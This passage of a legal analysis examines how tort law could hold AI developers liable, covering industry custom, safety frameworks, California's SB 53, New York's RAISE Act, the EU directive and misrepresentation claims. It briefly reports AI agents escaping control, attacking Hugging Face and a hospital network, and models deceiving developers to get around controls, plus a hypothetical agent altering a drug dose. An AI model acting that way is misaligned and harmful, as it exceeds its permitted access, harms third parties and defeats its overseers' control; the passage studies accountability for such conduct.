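An AI developer could likewise answer a published standard with evidence that its rivals ignore it. But the Iowa court described limits on custom. In an earlier case, it had refused to consider evidence that people commonly dumped spoiled molasses wherever they could, because that showed only that nobody took precautions. A custom must also cover the type of conduct at issue. This could matter to the hospital whose network was broken into by a developer's model while engineers were using the model in-house. If rivals test their models only before public release, their custom is weak evidence of what a developer should do before internal use.

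Medicine has traditionally been the main exception, because professional custom set the standard of care for doctors. Developers might want the same treatment, but even medicine is moving away from it. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the American Law Institute adopted a "reasonable physician" standard in 2024 that custom informs but does not determine.

Custom also plays a different role in strict liability claims, where a defendant can be liable no matter how careful it was. Summarizing a 2018 California Supreme Court decision, the law firm Severson & Werson says that a manufacturer generally cannot defend a product's design by showing that its competitors did the same. It may, however, be able to use their designs as evidence of what safer alternatives would have cost. The Raines have made such claims against OpenAI, so their jury might hear evidence about other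 chatbots to assess the cost of a safer design, but not to show that OpenAI's design was acceptable because its competitors did the same.

### *The T.J. Hooper*

The best-known American case on custom is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, in fair weather around midnight on March 8. By noon the next day a gale was blowing, and the last barge in each line began to leak off the New Jersey coast. Both sank after their crews escaped.

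Government forecasters broadcast weather reports by radio twice a day from Arlington, Virginia. On the morning of March 8 they predicted increasing winds. The master of another northbound tow put in at the breakwater because of that report and a falling barometer, and three more tows followed. The evening forecast was worse. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither forecast because their radios were broken. The radios belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner had not supplied them or checked that they worked.

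The tugs' owner argued that tug companies did not generally provide radios, and only one line did. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the barge formula in *Carroll Towing* fifteen years later, rejected this defense. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts decide what care is required, he reasoned, and some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." A radio cost little, was reasonably reliable, and could warn a tug's crew of danger in time to take shelter. The court held the tugs liable, but the barges' owner shared the blame because the barges were unseaworthy.

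This means that AI developers cannot protect themselves by all promising equally little. But Hand did not need to condemn a whole industry to decide the case, because he found "no custom at all." Some tugs had radios and others did not. When some have thought a device necessary, he wrote, a court can at least say that "they were right, and the others too slack." On this reasoning, a plaintiff may need to show only that a few developers take a precaution, rather than most, if the precaution is cheap and works.

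Many AI safeguards are harder to judge than a radio. A smaller developer might reasonably argue that it cannot afford monitoring as costly as OpenAI's and could get most of the benefit for less. Experts may also disagree about how well such monitoring works.

Hand gave weight to the four tows that took shelter, because courts rarely have evidence of how impartial experts acted at the time on the same facts. The closest equivalent in AI would be a rival developer that saw similar test results and delayed its own release. That would probably persuade a jury more than anything in a framework, because delaying a release costs money, which may not be true of publishing a promise.

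### Is there already a standard for AI?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts generally treat a company's failure to meet industry safety standards, customs and best practices as "strongly probative of negligence." They point out that this can push a company to do more than regulations require. A court will often conclude that a company was careless if it ignored a safety standard that its competitors widely follow.

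That is a fair account of an industry with a settled standard, although under section 13, which is more cautious, a departure is only evidence. But the account requires that competitors widely follow the standard, and in May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues described best practices for AI safety as still emerging. Their argument therefore depends on what has emerged since.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, think a usable standard already exists in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests that companies devise a plan to stop developing or deploying a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues note that many leading developers did not appear to have one. They cite *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that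 a court could prefer NIST's reasonable advice to the industry's common practice, and conclude that many AI companies already seem to be breaching a duty of care.

Kierans and colleagues are right that a voluntary standard can count in court, as the dugout recommendations did in Iowa, but their conclusion goes too far. NIST tells companies to apply its framework "as best suits their needs," and the halt plan is one suggested action in a long supplement. A developer could follow the guide in good faith and skip that action. Kierans and colleagues also treat the companies as having committed to NIST's standards. But in the 2023 White House commitments they cite, the companies promised to work toward sharing information through some forum or mechanism, and NIST's framework was an example of one.

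The absence of a plan also matters in a lawsuit only if it contributed to the injury. Suppose a criminal uses a released model to attack a bank, and the developer had not noticed anything wrong with the model. A plan to halt deployment would not have prevented the attack, because nobody would have used it.

More developers now have such plans in writing. Kierans and colleagues based their claim that many did not on a 2024 survey. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR later found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve published policies and conditions for halting development in eight. A plaintiff suing a developer whose policy lacks these conditions could therefore cite both NIST's advice and the practice of most competitors, which is a better argument than either alone.

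### What the frameworks share

METR also found that nine of the twelve policies include capability thresholds, nine include requirements on how often to run evaluations, and all twelve include some accountability mechanism. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists measures to protect model weights from theft as another common element.

Testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting the weights of powerful models are probably the best candidates for industry custom in a lawsuit. Both are fairly concrete, so it is possible to check whether a company did something of the kind. A developer that released a powerful model without testing its ability to hack would have trouble explaining why it did less than its main competitors. Accountability is more widespread but less useful, because almost any company can point to an executive or committee with some responsibility for safety.

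The agreement ends quickly when the question becomes how dangerous a model must be before a developer has to act. Anterola and colleagues set out the cybersecurity thresholds of three leading developers:

- OpenAI has two levels, based on what a model can do. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate an entire cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target. The higher level, "Critical," is the one that Astra reached.
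- Google DeepMind has one level, based on how much harm the model would add. In the September 2025 version that they examined, a model reaches it by giving enough help with major cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale."
- Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dated February 2026, although it continues to test for these abilities.

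Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. But a model could cross OpenAI's threshold and not Google DeepMind's, because a very capable model may add little harm if few criminals can get access to it. Custom may offer the least guidance on the most dangerous models. Anterola and colleagues find no equivalent to "Critical" at either of the other companies, so when OpenAI gave Astra that rating, it had no industry custom on such models to follow or break, at least on paper.

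Some developers differ even more. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasize the risks of particular uses rather than focusing only on catastrophes, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

### Could a jury apply these thresholds?

A jury could apply OpenAI's "High" threshold. An expert could describe the model's test results and say whether the model could carry out an attack from start to finish, though the two sides would argue about what counts as "reasonably" defended.

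Google DeepMind's version is harder to apply. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success, then comparing the result with and without AI. If criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, each causing $1 million of damage if it succeeds, and a new model raises their success rate from 1 percent to 2 percent, expected annual damage rises from $10 million to $20 million. A jury could not tell from the phrase "severe scale" whether the added $10 million is enough.

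The real numbers are also very uncertain. As a starting point, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other inputs as illustrative, and they think the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any number.

Developers have sometimes openly left thresholds and safeguards to be defined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy on abilities that might pose serious risks. Anthropic wrote that the exact threshold and the required safeguards "are not clear at present" and that it would try to settle them in a future version. So a plaintiff cannot accuse another company of falling below a threshold that Anthropic had not yet set.

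Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, so that outsiders could check whether a model had crossed one. If most developers adopted these, plaintiffs would have a much clearer custom to cite. For now, plaintiffs can use other developers' frameworks to show that a developer skipped a whole category of precaution, but will find it much harder to show that the developer set a threshold too high.

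### A handful of firms and their promises

Twelve companies is a small group, but probably not too small to have a custom. The Iowa court was willing to let jurors learn about nine dugouts. It also quoted the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham, who thinks courts seem to assume that a custom requires at least a majority of the relevant firms, though some courts want a practice to be nearly universal. A practice followed by nine of the twelve companies would meet the first test and might fail the second.

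The benchmark would depend heavily on which firms count as comparable. Section 13 refers to others "in like circumstances," so a small developer could argue that OpenAI and Google are too rich to be a fair comparison, and OpenAI could argue that a company with much weaker models faces different risks. If only three or four leading developers are comparable, a single unusual policy makes a large difference to the benchmark.

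A plaintiff hurt by an early model will also have trouble showing that any of these practices were customary when the developer released it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in the same month as the Seoul summit, and more than half of the frameworks counted in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* were announced in 2025.

A more serious problem is that custom means what firms do, and a framework is mainly a statement of what a firm intends to do. If nine developers promise a test and only three run it, the custom may be not to run it. SB 53 narrows this gap for large developers, but the developers themselves write the transparency reports that would show what they did. Firms can also do more than they promise, as with Anthropic's continued cybersecurity tests.

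The hearsay rule makes it harder for plaintiffs to use another developer's framework. A developer's own framework is admissible against it, but a rival's framework is a statement by someone outside the lawsuit. The plaintiff could probably use it to show that people in the industry had thought of a precaution, but would need another way to prove that the rival actually takes the precaution, such as expert testimony. An expert witness may rely on the framework if experts in the field reasonably rely on such documents, although the judge might not let the jury read it.

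Testimony from people who know what several developers do would be better. Under the Iowa rule, such a witness only has to know the custom as a fact and need not offer an expert opinion. A former employee of two AI companies could qualify, as could an outside evaluator who has tested models for several. But former employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, and evaluators depend on developers for access to their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise a related concern about expert witnesses, because many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies they would be judging. Plaintiffs can subpoena a rival's records, but the rival will probably object that they contain trade secrets.

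Plaintiffs should therefore find it easier to prove that a precaution was known and feasible than that it was customary. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, proof of knowledge and feasibility may be enough without proof of custom if the precaution was cheap.

### The EU code and the White House accord

Commitments that several developers have made to a government avoid some of these problems because every signatory accepts the same text. The most detailed is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Kierans and colleagues explain that following an approved code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that sign the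 chapter agree to write a safety framework, assess these risks before release and report to the EU's AI Office. Most of the leading American developers signed at least this chapter in 2025, but Meta refused.

In an American court, the code would be most useful as evidence of feasibility. A developer that runs a test to satisfy European regulators cannot easily argue that the same test was impractical for a model it sold in Texas. A plaintiff would still have to get the code admitted, and some American judges exclude foreign rules because they might confuse the jury. Developers' internal documents would be the best evidence, but they would be hard to obtain because the AI Act gives the AI Office, but not injured people, a right of access to them.

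The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is American and more recent, but much thinner. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into systems, and undergo independent audits. An independent committee of each board is to review reports on the controls. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves." President Trump called the agreement "morally binding," and the White House announced no means of enforcement.

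A plaintiff could use the accord in a negligence case even though it lacks enforcement, because a custom needs no enforcement either. If the defendant signed the accord, the plaintiff could use it much like a promise in the defendant's own framework. Against a developer that did not sign, it would still be evidence of what six major competitors considered reasonable. It is also easy to check whether a company has the board committee and the audits.

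But it is too early to call any of this custom. The accord was two months old at the start of December 2026, and a plaintiff would have to show that the companies had set up the committees and hired the auditors. The accord is also weak evidence of what was customary in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It could matter more in a case about an injury in 2028, if by then five of the six companies have had outside auditors examine their controls every year and the defendant has not.

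## Does breaking a disclosure law prove negligence?

Breaking a disclosure law probably does not prove negligence by itself. An injured person has a reasonable argument for negligence if a developer broke a specific promise in its framework and this led to the injury. But SB 53 is an unusual safety statute because each developer writes many of the rules it must follow, and no court has decided in a reported case whether breaking such rules has the same effect as breaking an ordinary safety law.

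The argument depends on negligence per se, the rule that violating certain safety statutes establishes or presumes a breach of the duty of care. If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian doesn't have to persuade a jury that a careful driver would have stopped, because the legislature has already decided that. The rule would help the hospital whose network a developer's model broke into after the developer skipped a promised test. The hospital would still have to prove that skipping the test caused the break-in, but it might not have to prove that a careful company would have run the test.

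Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a person is negligent if they violate a statute without an excuse, the statute is designed to protect against the type of accident they caused, and the victim is someone it was meant to protect. Most states follow this rule, so an unexcused violation settles the question of breach. California presumes negligence but lets the defendant rebut the presumption. Illinois treats a violation as prima facie evidence of negligence, but a jury may find that other evidence outweighs it. Massachusetts treats a violation as just some evidence of negligence. Illinois now has a frontier AI law, as do California and New York, so similar violations could have different effects in different states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

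### The hospital's case under California law

California's rule is in *Evidence Code section 669*. A court presumes that the defendant failed to use due care if:

- the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation of a public entity
- the violation proximately caused death or injury to a person or property
- the injury resulted from the kind of occurrence that the law was meant to prevent
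- the injured person belonged to the class of people that the law was meant to protect

The jury normally decides whether there was a violation and whether it caused the injury, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction. The judge decides whether the law covers this kind of accident and victim.

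If the developer in the hospital case is large enough for SB 53 to require a framework, the act required it to run the test it had promised. The hospital could then probably prove a violation.

The developer's best reply is that the legislature never required this test. The Judicial Council quotes a 1993 decision, *Ramirez v. Plough*, in which the California Supreme Court explained that courts adopt a legislature's standard when it "has generalized a standard from the experience of the community." In SB 53, the legislature let each company choose its own tests. If two developers skipped the same test and both their models broke into hospital computer systems, a court would presume negligence only against the developer that had promised the test. That seems a strange result for a rule meant to reflect the legislature's judgment about what is safe.

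California Evidence Code section 669.1 also supports the developer by analogy. It provides that a government agency's manual for its own employees does not trigger the presumption unless the government has formally adopted the manual as a statute, ordinance or regulation. Giving a private company's manual more force would be odd. The hospital can answer that it is relying on SB 53 itself, which the legislature formally adopted and which contains the words "comply with." This is a fair reading of the text, but it doesn't explain why the company's choice of test should define reasonable care.

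The hospital also has to show that SB 53 was meant to prevent this kind of accident. In the classic case, *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), an English shipowner failed to install pens that the law required for animals on board, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep into the sea. The pens might have saved them, but the plaintiff lost because Parliament had required pens to stop the spread of disease.

SB 53 covers unsupervised cyberattacks by models only as part of a "catastrophic risk," and the developer would argue that a $6 million repair bill is far below the $1 billion in that term's definition. The hospital could reply that the definition describes a risk rather than an outcome, and that a model that breaks into networks on its own might do enormous damage even if this one did much less. A judge could reasonably go either way. The Raines would have a much weaker argument, because nothing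 in the definition resembles a chatbot encouraging one user to harm himself.

The easiest requirement to meet is probably that the plaintiff belongs to the class of people the law protects. The legislature referred in its findings to "protection of the public," and anyone could be a victim of the events it listed.

Even if the hospital met all four requirements, the developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a person of ordinary prudence who wanted to obey the law would have done. A driver whose brakes failed soon after a mechanic checked them might succeed. A developer that reasonably misread an unclear sentence in its framework might too, but one that skipped a test to beat a rival to market probably would not.

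### Missing, broken and weak frameworks

The same argument is much less useful if the developer published no framework. That would clearly violate SB 53, but the hospital would have trouble connecting the violation to the break-in, since publishing a framework does not by itself stop a model from attacking a network. The hospital could argue that a developer forced to write a framework would have promised the test and then run it, but this is mostly guesswork, because the developer could have complied with SB 53 by promising something else.

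A developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it has probably not violated SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing shortly before the bill passed, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures." A plaintiff injured by such a developer's model would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, where the weakness of the framework could still matter. The vetoed SB 1047 would have directed courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

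This means plaintiffs could use negligence per se against developers that make specific promises but not against those that avoid them, which would give developers a reason to promise less.

### Can private plaintiffs use a violation?

SB 53 allows civil penalties to be recovered "in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General." Developers will argue that the legislature therefore meant to keep private plaintiffs out. The act supports this argument by expressly letting whistleblowers sue over retaliation and recover attorney's fees, which shows that the legislature knew how to authorize private suits and did not do so for people injured by AI. The omission was not an oversight, since legislators had to satisfy a governor who had vetoed the bill's predecessor. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the act in its headline as having traded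 away liability provisions.

Developers can also point to the act's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for future policy while trusting companies to design their own risk management. The finding that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" fits this account fairly well, because the legislature seems to have hoped for such care without trying to define it.

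Plaintiffs have a good answer to the point about the Attorney General. The hospital would be suing for negligence, as it could have before SB 53 existed, and not for a penalty under the act. It would use the violation to help prove breach. According to the Judicial Council's instruction, negligence per se "is not a separate cause of action" but an evidentiary presumption. Similarly, only the government can prosecute a driver for running a red light, but an injured pedestrian can still cite the violation in a negligence suit.

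Plaintiffs can also cite the clause in AGORA's copy of SB 53 that preserves existing rights and remedies, because section 669 has been part of California law since 1967. The legislature excluded section 669 from the California Consumer Privacy Act by providing that nothing in the act may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law, but it put no such sentence in SB 53.

Courts have disagreed about a similar question in lawsuits over stolen personal data. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair business practices. In litigation over the 2017 Equifax data breach, a federal judge in Georgia nevertheless let consumers base a negligence per se claim on section 5. In a case over a breach at the restaurant chain Sonic, a federal judge in Ohio rejected such a claim because section 5 contains no objective standard of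 conduct. A framework that promises a particular test is much more specific than section 5, but the company chose the standard itself.

Plaintiffs probably have the better argument on the enforcement clause, but their negligence per se claim may still fail because SB 53 contains so little of the standard they want a court to adopt. Even then, the framework would not be kept out of the case, and under *Dillenbeck* the jury could treat the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

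California's Unfair Competition Law gives private plaintiffs another way to sue. It bans unlawful business practices, and plaintiffs can often use it to challenge violations of statutes that give them no right to sue. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. They can obtain injunctions and restitution but not damages, so the hospital could not use this law to recover the cost of repairing its systems.

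### New York's RAISE Act

The same dispute could arise under New York's RAISE Act once it takes effect in January 2027. The state enforces that act too, so developers will again argue that private plaintiffs cannot rely on a violation, and plaintiffs will reply that they are suing for negligence, not for the penalty.

A plaintiff who won that argument would gain more in New York than in California. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself unless the driver had an excuse. The rule applies to state statutes that impose a specific duty. A developer would argue that a duty to follow a framework is not specific, because the act does not specify which commitments the framework must contain.

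If the new office in the Department of Financial Services required particular tests, a plaintiff could point to a clearer standard. But New York courts generally treat breaking an agency's rule as only some evidence of negligence.

### Why obeying the law is not a full defense

Developers that follow their frameworks will want to cite this in their defense. Under section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, complying with a relevant statute is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find that the defendant should have done more, mainly because a safety statute usually sets a minimum. Legislators cannot anticipate every situation, and a company may know about a danger they did not foresee.

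The Judicial Council cites *Jacobs Farm v. Western Farm Service* (2010), among other cases. A company had sprayed pesticides on fields near an organic herb farm, and the chemicals later drifted onto the herbs and made them unsellable. A California appeals court upheld a verdict of about $1 million for the farm, even though the company argued that it had followed the pesticide laws.

*Ramirez v. Plough* shows that complying with regulations is sometimes enough to defeat a negligence claim. A child became severely ill after taking aspirin, and his mother, who read only Spanish, could not read the warning. Regulators required the warning only in English, and the California Supreme Court adopted that rule as the standard of care and ruled for the manufacturer. A developer could cite *Ramirez*, but that case involved detailed rules on what aspirin labels must contain, and no California regulator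 has decided which tests an AI model must pass.

Compliance with SB 53 should therefore carry limited weight. Ramakrishnan describes advance regulation of these models as "anemic," and obeying a law that lets a company choose its own precautions is weak evidence that it chose enough. Compliance could matter more if a developer had promised strict safeguards, followed them carefully, and suffered an accident anyway. But then the safeguards themselves would be the evidence of care, and compliance with the statute would add little. Lawmakers could change this by creating a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies meeting stated conditions.

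### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, there was no reported penalty or court decision under SB 53. Accusations have come mainly from the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

The first allegation, in February 2026, was that OpenAI violated California's new AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The watchdog group said this rating triggered special safeguards under OpenAI's framework against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

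OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

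The Midas Project has the stronger point about timing, because a company that can explain an ambiguous promise when it releases a model could usually have corrected the promise beforehand. But the dispute also shows why negligence per se would often be hard to use. Before presuming negligence, a jury would have to decide what the framework meant, and OpenAI could then argue that it had made a reasonable effort to comply. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

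In September the group also said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is right, it would be easier to prove than the claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether an assessment has been published. The violation would probably be less useful to an injured person, who would have to show that publication would have prevented the injury.

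In September, California Attorney General Bonta's office announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, and at the end of the month it served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on November 16, but judging by the complaint's title, not under SB 53.

The state's choice may be explained by the fact that SB 53 provides only for penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

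SB 53 may also be a poor fit for the incident. Developers must report a "critical safety incident," but losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Many escapes would meet neither definition. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it is unclear how many of these incidents the company had to report. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

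The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual reports on critical safety incidents in January 2027. The reports will be anonymized, so an injured person will probably not be able to tell which developer was involved.

### The European Union's presumption of defect

European law will soon give some injured people a clearer version of this argument. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove a defect but not negligence. Courts must presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the harm that occurred, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. A developer's breach of its own framework would not trigger this presumption by itself, because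 the framework is not a mandatory requirement. A claimant would have to show that the developer also broke a legal duty, perhaps the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and that this duty counts as a product safety requirement. It is not yet clear whether the AI Act duty does. The directive compensates only individuals, so the hospital could not use it to recover its repair costs. A patient injured because the hospital's systems failed might have a claim.

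## When can a statement in a framework support a misrepresentation claim?

A developer can be liable for misrepresentation if it says it has done something it has not, and someone relies on the statement and suffers harm. A broken promise is usually not enough, because a promise is false only if the developer did not intend to keep it. Reliance is a bigger problem for most injured people, since few will have read a framework. State attorneys general can usually sue over misleading statements without proving that anyone relied on them. By late November 2026, at least eleven states had sued OpenAI, partly over what it had said about safety.

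A plaintiff claiming misrepresentation has to show that a statement in the framework was false or misleading when the developer made it, because the statement itself is the wrong. In a negligence case, the wrong is the developer's carelessness, and a broken promise is evidence of it.

### Fraud and careless statements

Fraud is the hardest of these claims to prove. In California, as in most states, the plaintiff must show that:

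- the developer misrepresented a material fact
- it knew the statement was false, or made it recklessly without knowing whether it was true
- it intended people to rely on the statement
- the plaintiff reasonably relied on it
- the plaintiff suffered a loss as a result

Under section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions is liable for negligent misrepresentation if they lose money by justifiably relying on it, even if the business believed the information was true. Suppose a bank pays $3 million to build a customer service system on a model because the developer told it that outside experts had tested the model for leaks of personal data. No one had tested it, and the bank has to scrap the system. The bank could claim its loss if the developer should have known that the statement was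 false, unless their contract ruled out reliance on such statements.

Section 552 normally protects only a limited group of people whom the speaker meant to guide or knew the information would reach. The California Supreme Court adopted this limit for auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), partly because one careless audit can reach a very large number of investors. A bank that received the statement from the developer's sales staff would belong to this group, but one that found it on a public website might not.

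Under a wider rule, anyone with a public duty to supply information can be liable to the whole class of people the duty is meant to benefit. A plaintiff could argue that SB 53 creates such a duty by requiring developers to publish frameworks. The developer would probably win on this point, because the rule covers only the kinds of transactions in which the duty is meant to protect people, and the legislature was trying to prevent catastrophes, not to help banks choose software.

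Sections 310 and 311 of the same Restatement cover physical harm. They matter more to injured people because the person who was hurt need not be the one who relied on the statement.

| Claim | The developer's state of mind | Who must rely | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Knew the statement was false, or was reckless | The plaintiff | Mainly financial |
| Section 552 | Careless | The plaintiff, usually as one of a limited group | Financial |
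| Section 310 | Knew the statement was false, or knew it lacked the knowledge it claimed | The plaintiff or someone else | Physical |
| Section 311 | Careless | Whoever received the information | Physical, including harm to others whom the developer should have expected to be in danger |

In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), Hanberry bought a pair of shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal, then slipped on a vinyl floor and was injured. She sued the magazine's publisher, which had told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good ones. She alleged that it had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly. A California appeals court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation, although the publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes. A developer that says it has tested a model for some danger is making a similar statement, and its position is weaker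 than the publisher's because it also made the product.

The California Supreme Court went further in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). A 13-year-old girl alleged that a vice principal had molested her at school. Officials at his former districts had written him glowing recommendations, despite allegedly knowing of complaints of sexual misconduct with students. The girl had never seen the letters, but her school district had allegedly relied on them when it hired him. The court adopted sections 310 and 311 and let her sue the districts that had recommended him.

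The court also treated the letters as misleading half-truths. The officials could have declined to recommend the man, but once they had praised him without reservation, they could not leave out what they knew. A developer's report that lists the dangerous-capability tests a model passed and omits the one it failed could also be a misleading half-truth, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Who relies on a framework?

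The hospital whose network a developer's model attacked would have no claim under these rules. It was not the developer's customer, it had probably never read the framework, and nobody else seems to have endangered it by relying on the framework. It might argue that regulators would have stepped in if they had known about the skipped test. That would be very hard to prove, and the decision in *Randi W.*, to hire a particular man for a particular job, was much more direct.

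Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent to manage patient records after reading in the developer's transparency report that the company tested the agent for unauthorized changes to data. Nobody ran the test. The agent alters a patient's drug dose, and the patient is badly hurt. The patient could sue under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, even without having heard of the developer, because the hospital relied on the report and the developer should have expected patients to be in danger if it was wrong. The most important evidence would be the hospital's records of how it chose the agent, because they would show whether anyone read the report and whether it affected the decision.

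Business customers are the most likely to prove reliance, because they often send suppliers security questionnaires and keep the answers. An ordinary user who says she chose a chatbot because of a framework's section on biological weapons will have trouble persuading a jury.

A user's general impression that the company was careful, drawn from news coverage and advertisements, is usually too vague to establish reliance for common-law fraud. In *Mirkin v. Wasserman* (1993), the California Supreme Court refused to presume that investors had relied on misstatements they had never read or heard, even though the statements might have affected the share price. A user can sometimes rely on a statement that reached her indirectly, for example through a journalist, but she still has to identify it.

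### Facts, promises, opinions and puffery

Even a plaintiff who relied on a framework needs a sentence that can be false. Developers mix several kinds of sentence in these documents.

Statements of past or present fact are the best basis for a claim. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI said that it had worked with more than 100 outside testers. The company's records should show whether that is true. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that all its models were operating under its second level of safety standards. This was also mostly a statement of fact, although deciding whether a model met the standards would take some judgment.

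Promises are harder to use. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. A company that makes such a promise sincerely and later breaks it has not misrepresented anything, because the only fact it asserted was its intention at the time. An English judge said in *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice* (1885) that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. California law accordingly treats a promise as deceit if the speaker did not intend to keep it.

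The California Supreme Court held in *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985) that a broken promise does not by itself prove that the promisor never intended to keep it. Plaintiffs need evidence from around the time of the promise. If a developer published a commitment to eight weeks of outside testing after managers had approved a launch schedule that left room for one, a jury could infer that the managers never meant to keep it. A budget with no money for outside testers would also support that inference. If the managers changed the schedule six months later because a rival released a model, the promise was probably sincere, and the plaintiff would have to sue for negligence instead. California courts have also refused to treat a careless promise as negligent misrepresentation, so a misrepresentation claim based on a broken promise requires proof of fraud.

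The annual reviews that SB 53 requires help plaintiffs show that a developer did not intend to keep a promise. If a developer has skipped a promised test on three models in a row and then republishes the promise unchanged, it is much harder to believe that the developer intends to run the test on the fourth.

An opinion usually cannot support a misrepresentation claim if the speaker honestly holds it. For example, nobody could successfully sue OpenAI for writing in the first version of its framework that it believed the scientific study of catastrophic AI risks had fallen far short of what was needed. But an opinion can imply facts. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI has to decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a highly capable model. If it announced that they did, readers would assume that someone had evaluated the safeguards. The announcement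 could be misleading if nobody had, or if the evaluators had reached the opposite conclusion.

Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In its 2025 framework, xAI wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security" while developing its models. A plaintiff could not easily prove that xAI failed to consider them seriously. The same sentence could be more damaging to xAI if it appeared beside a specific false claim, since courts usually read a statement in context.

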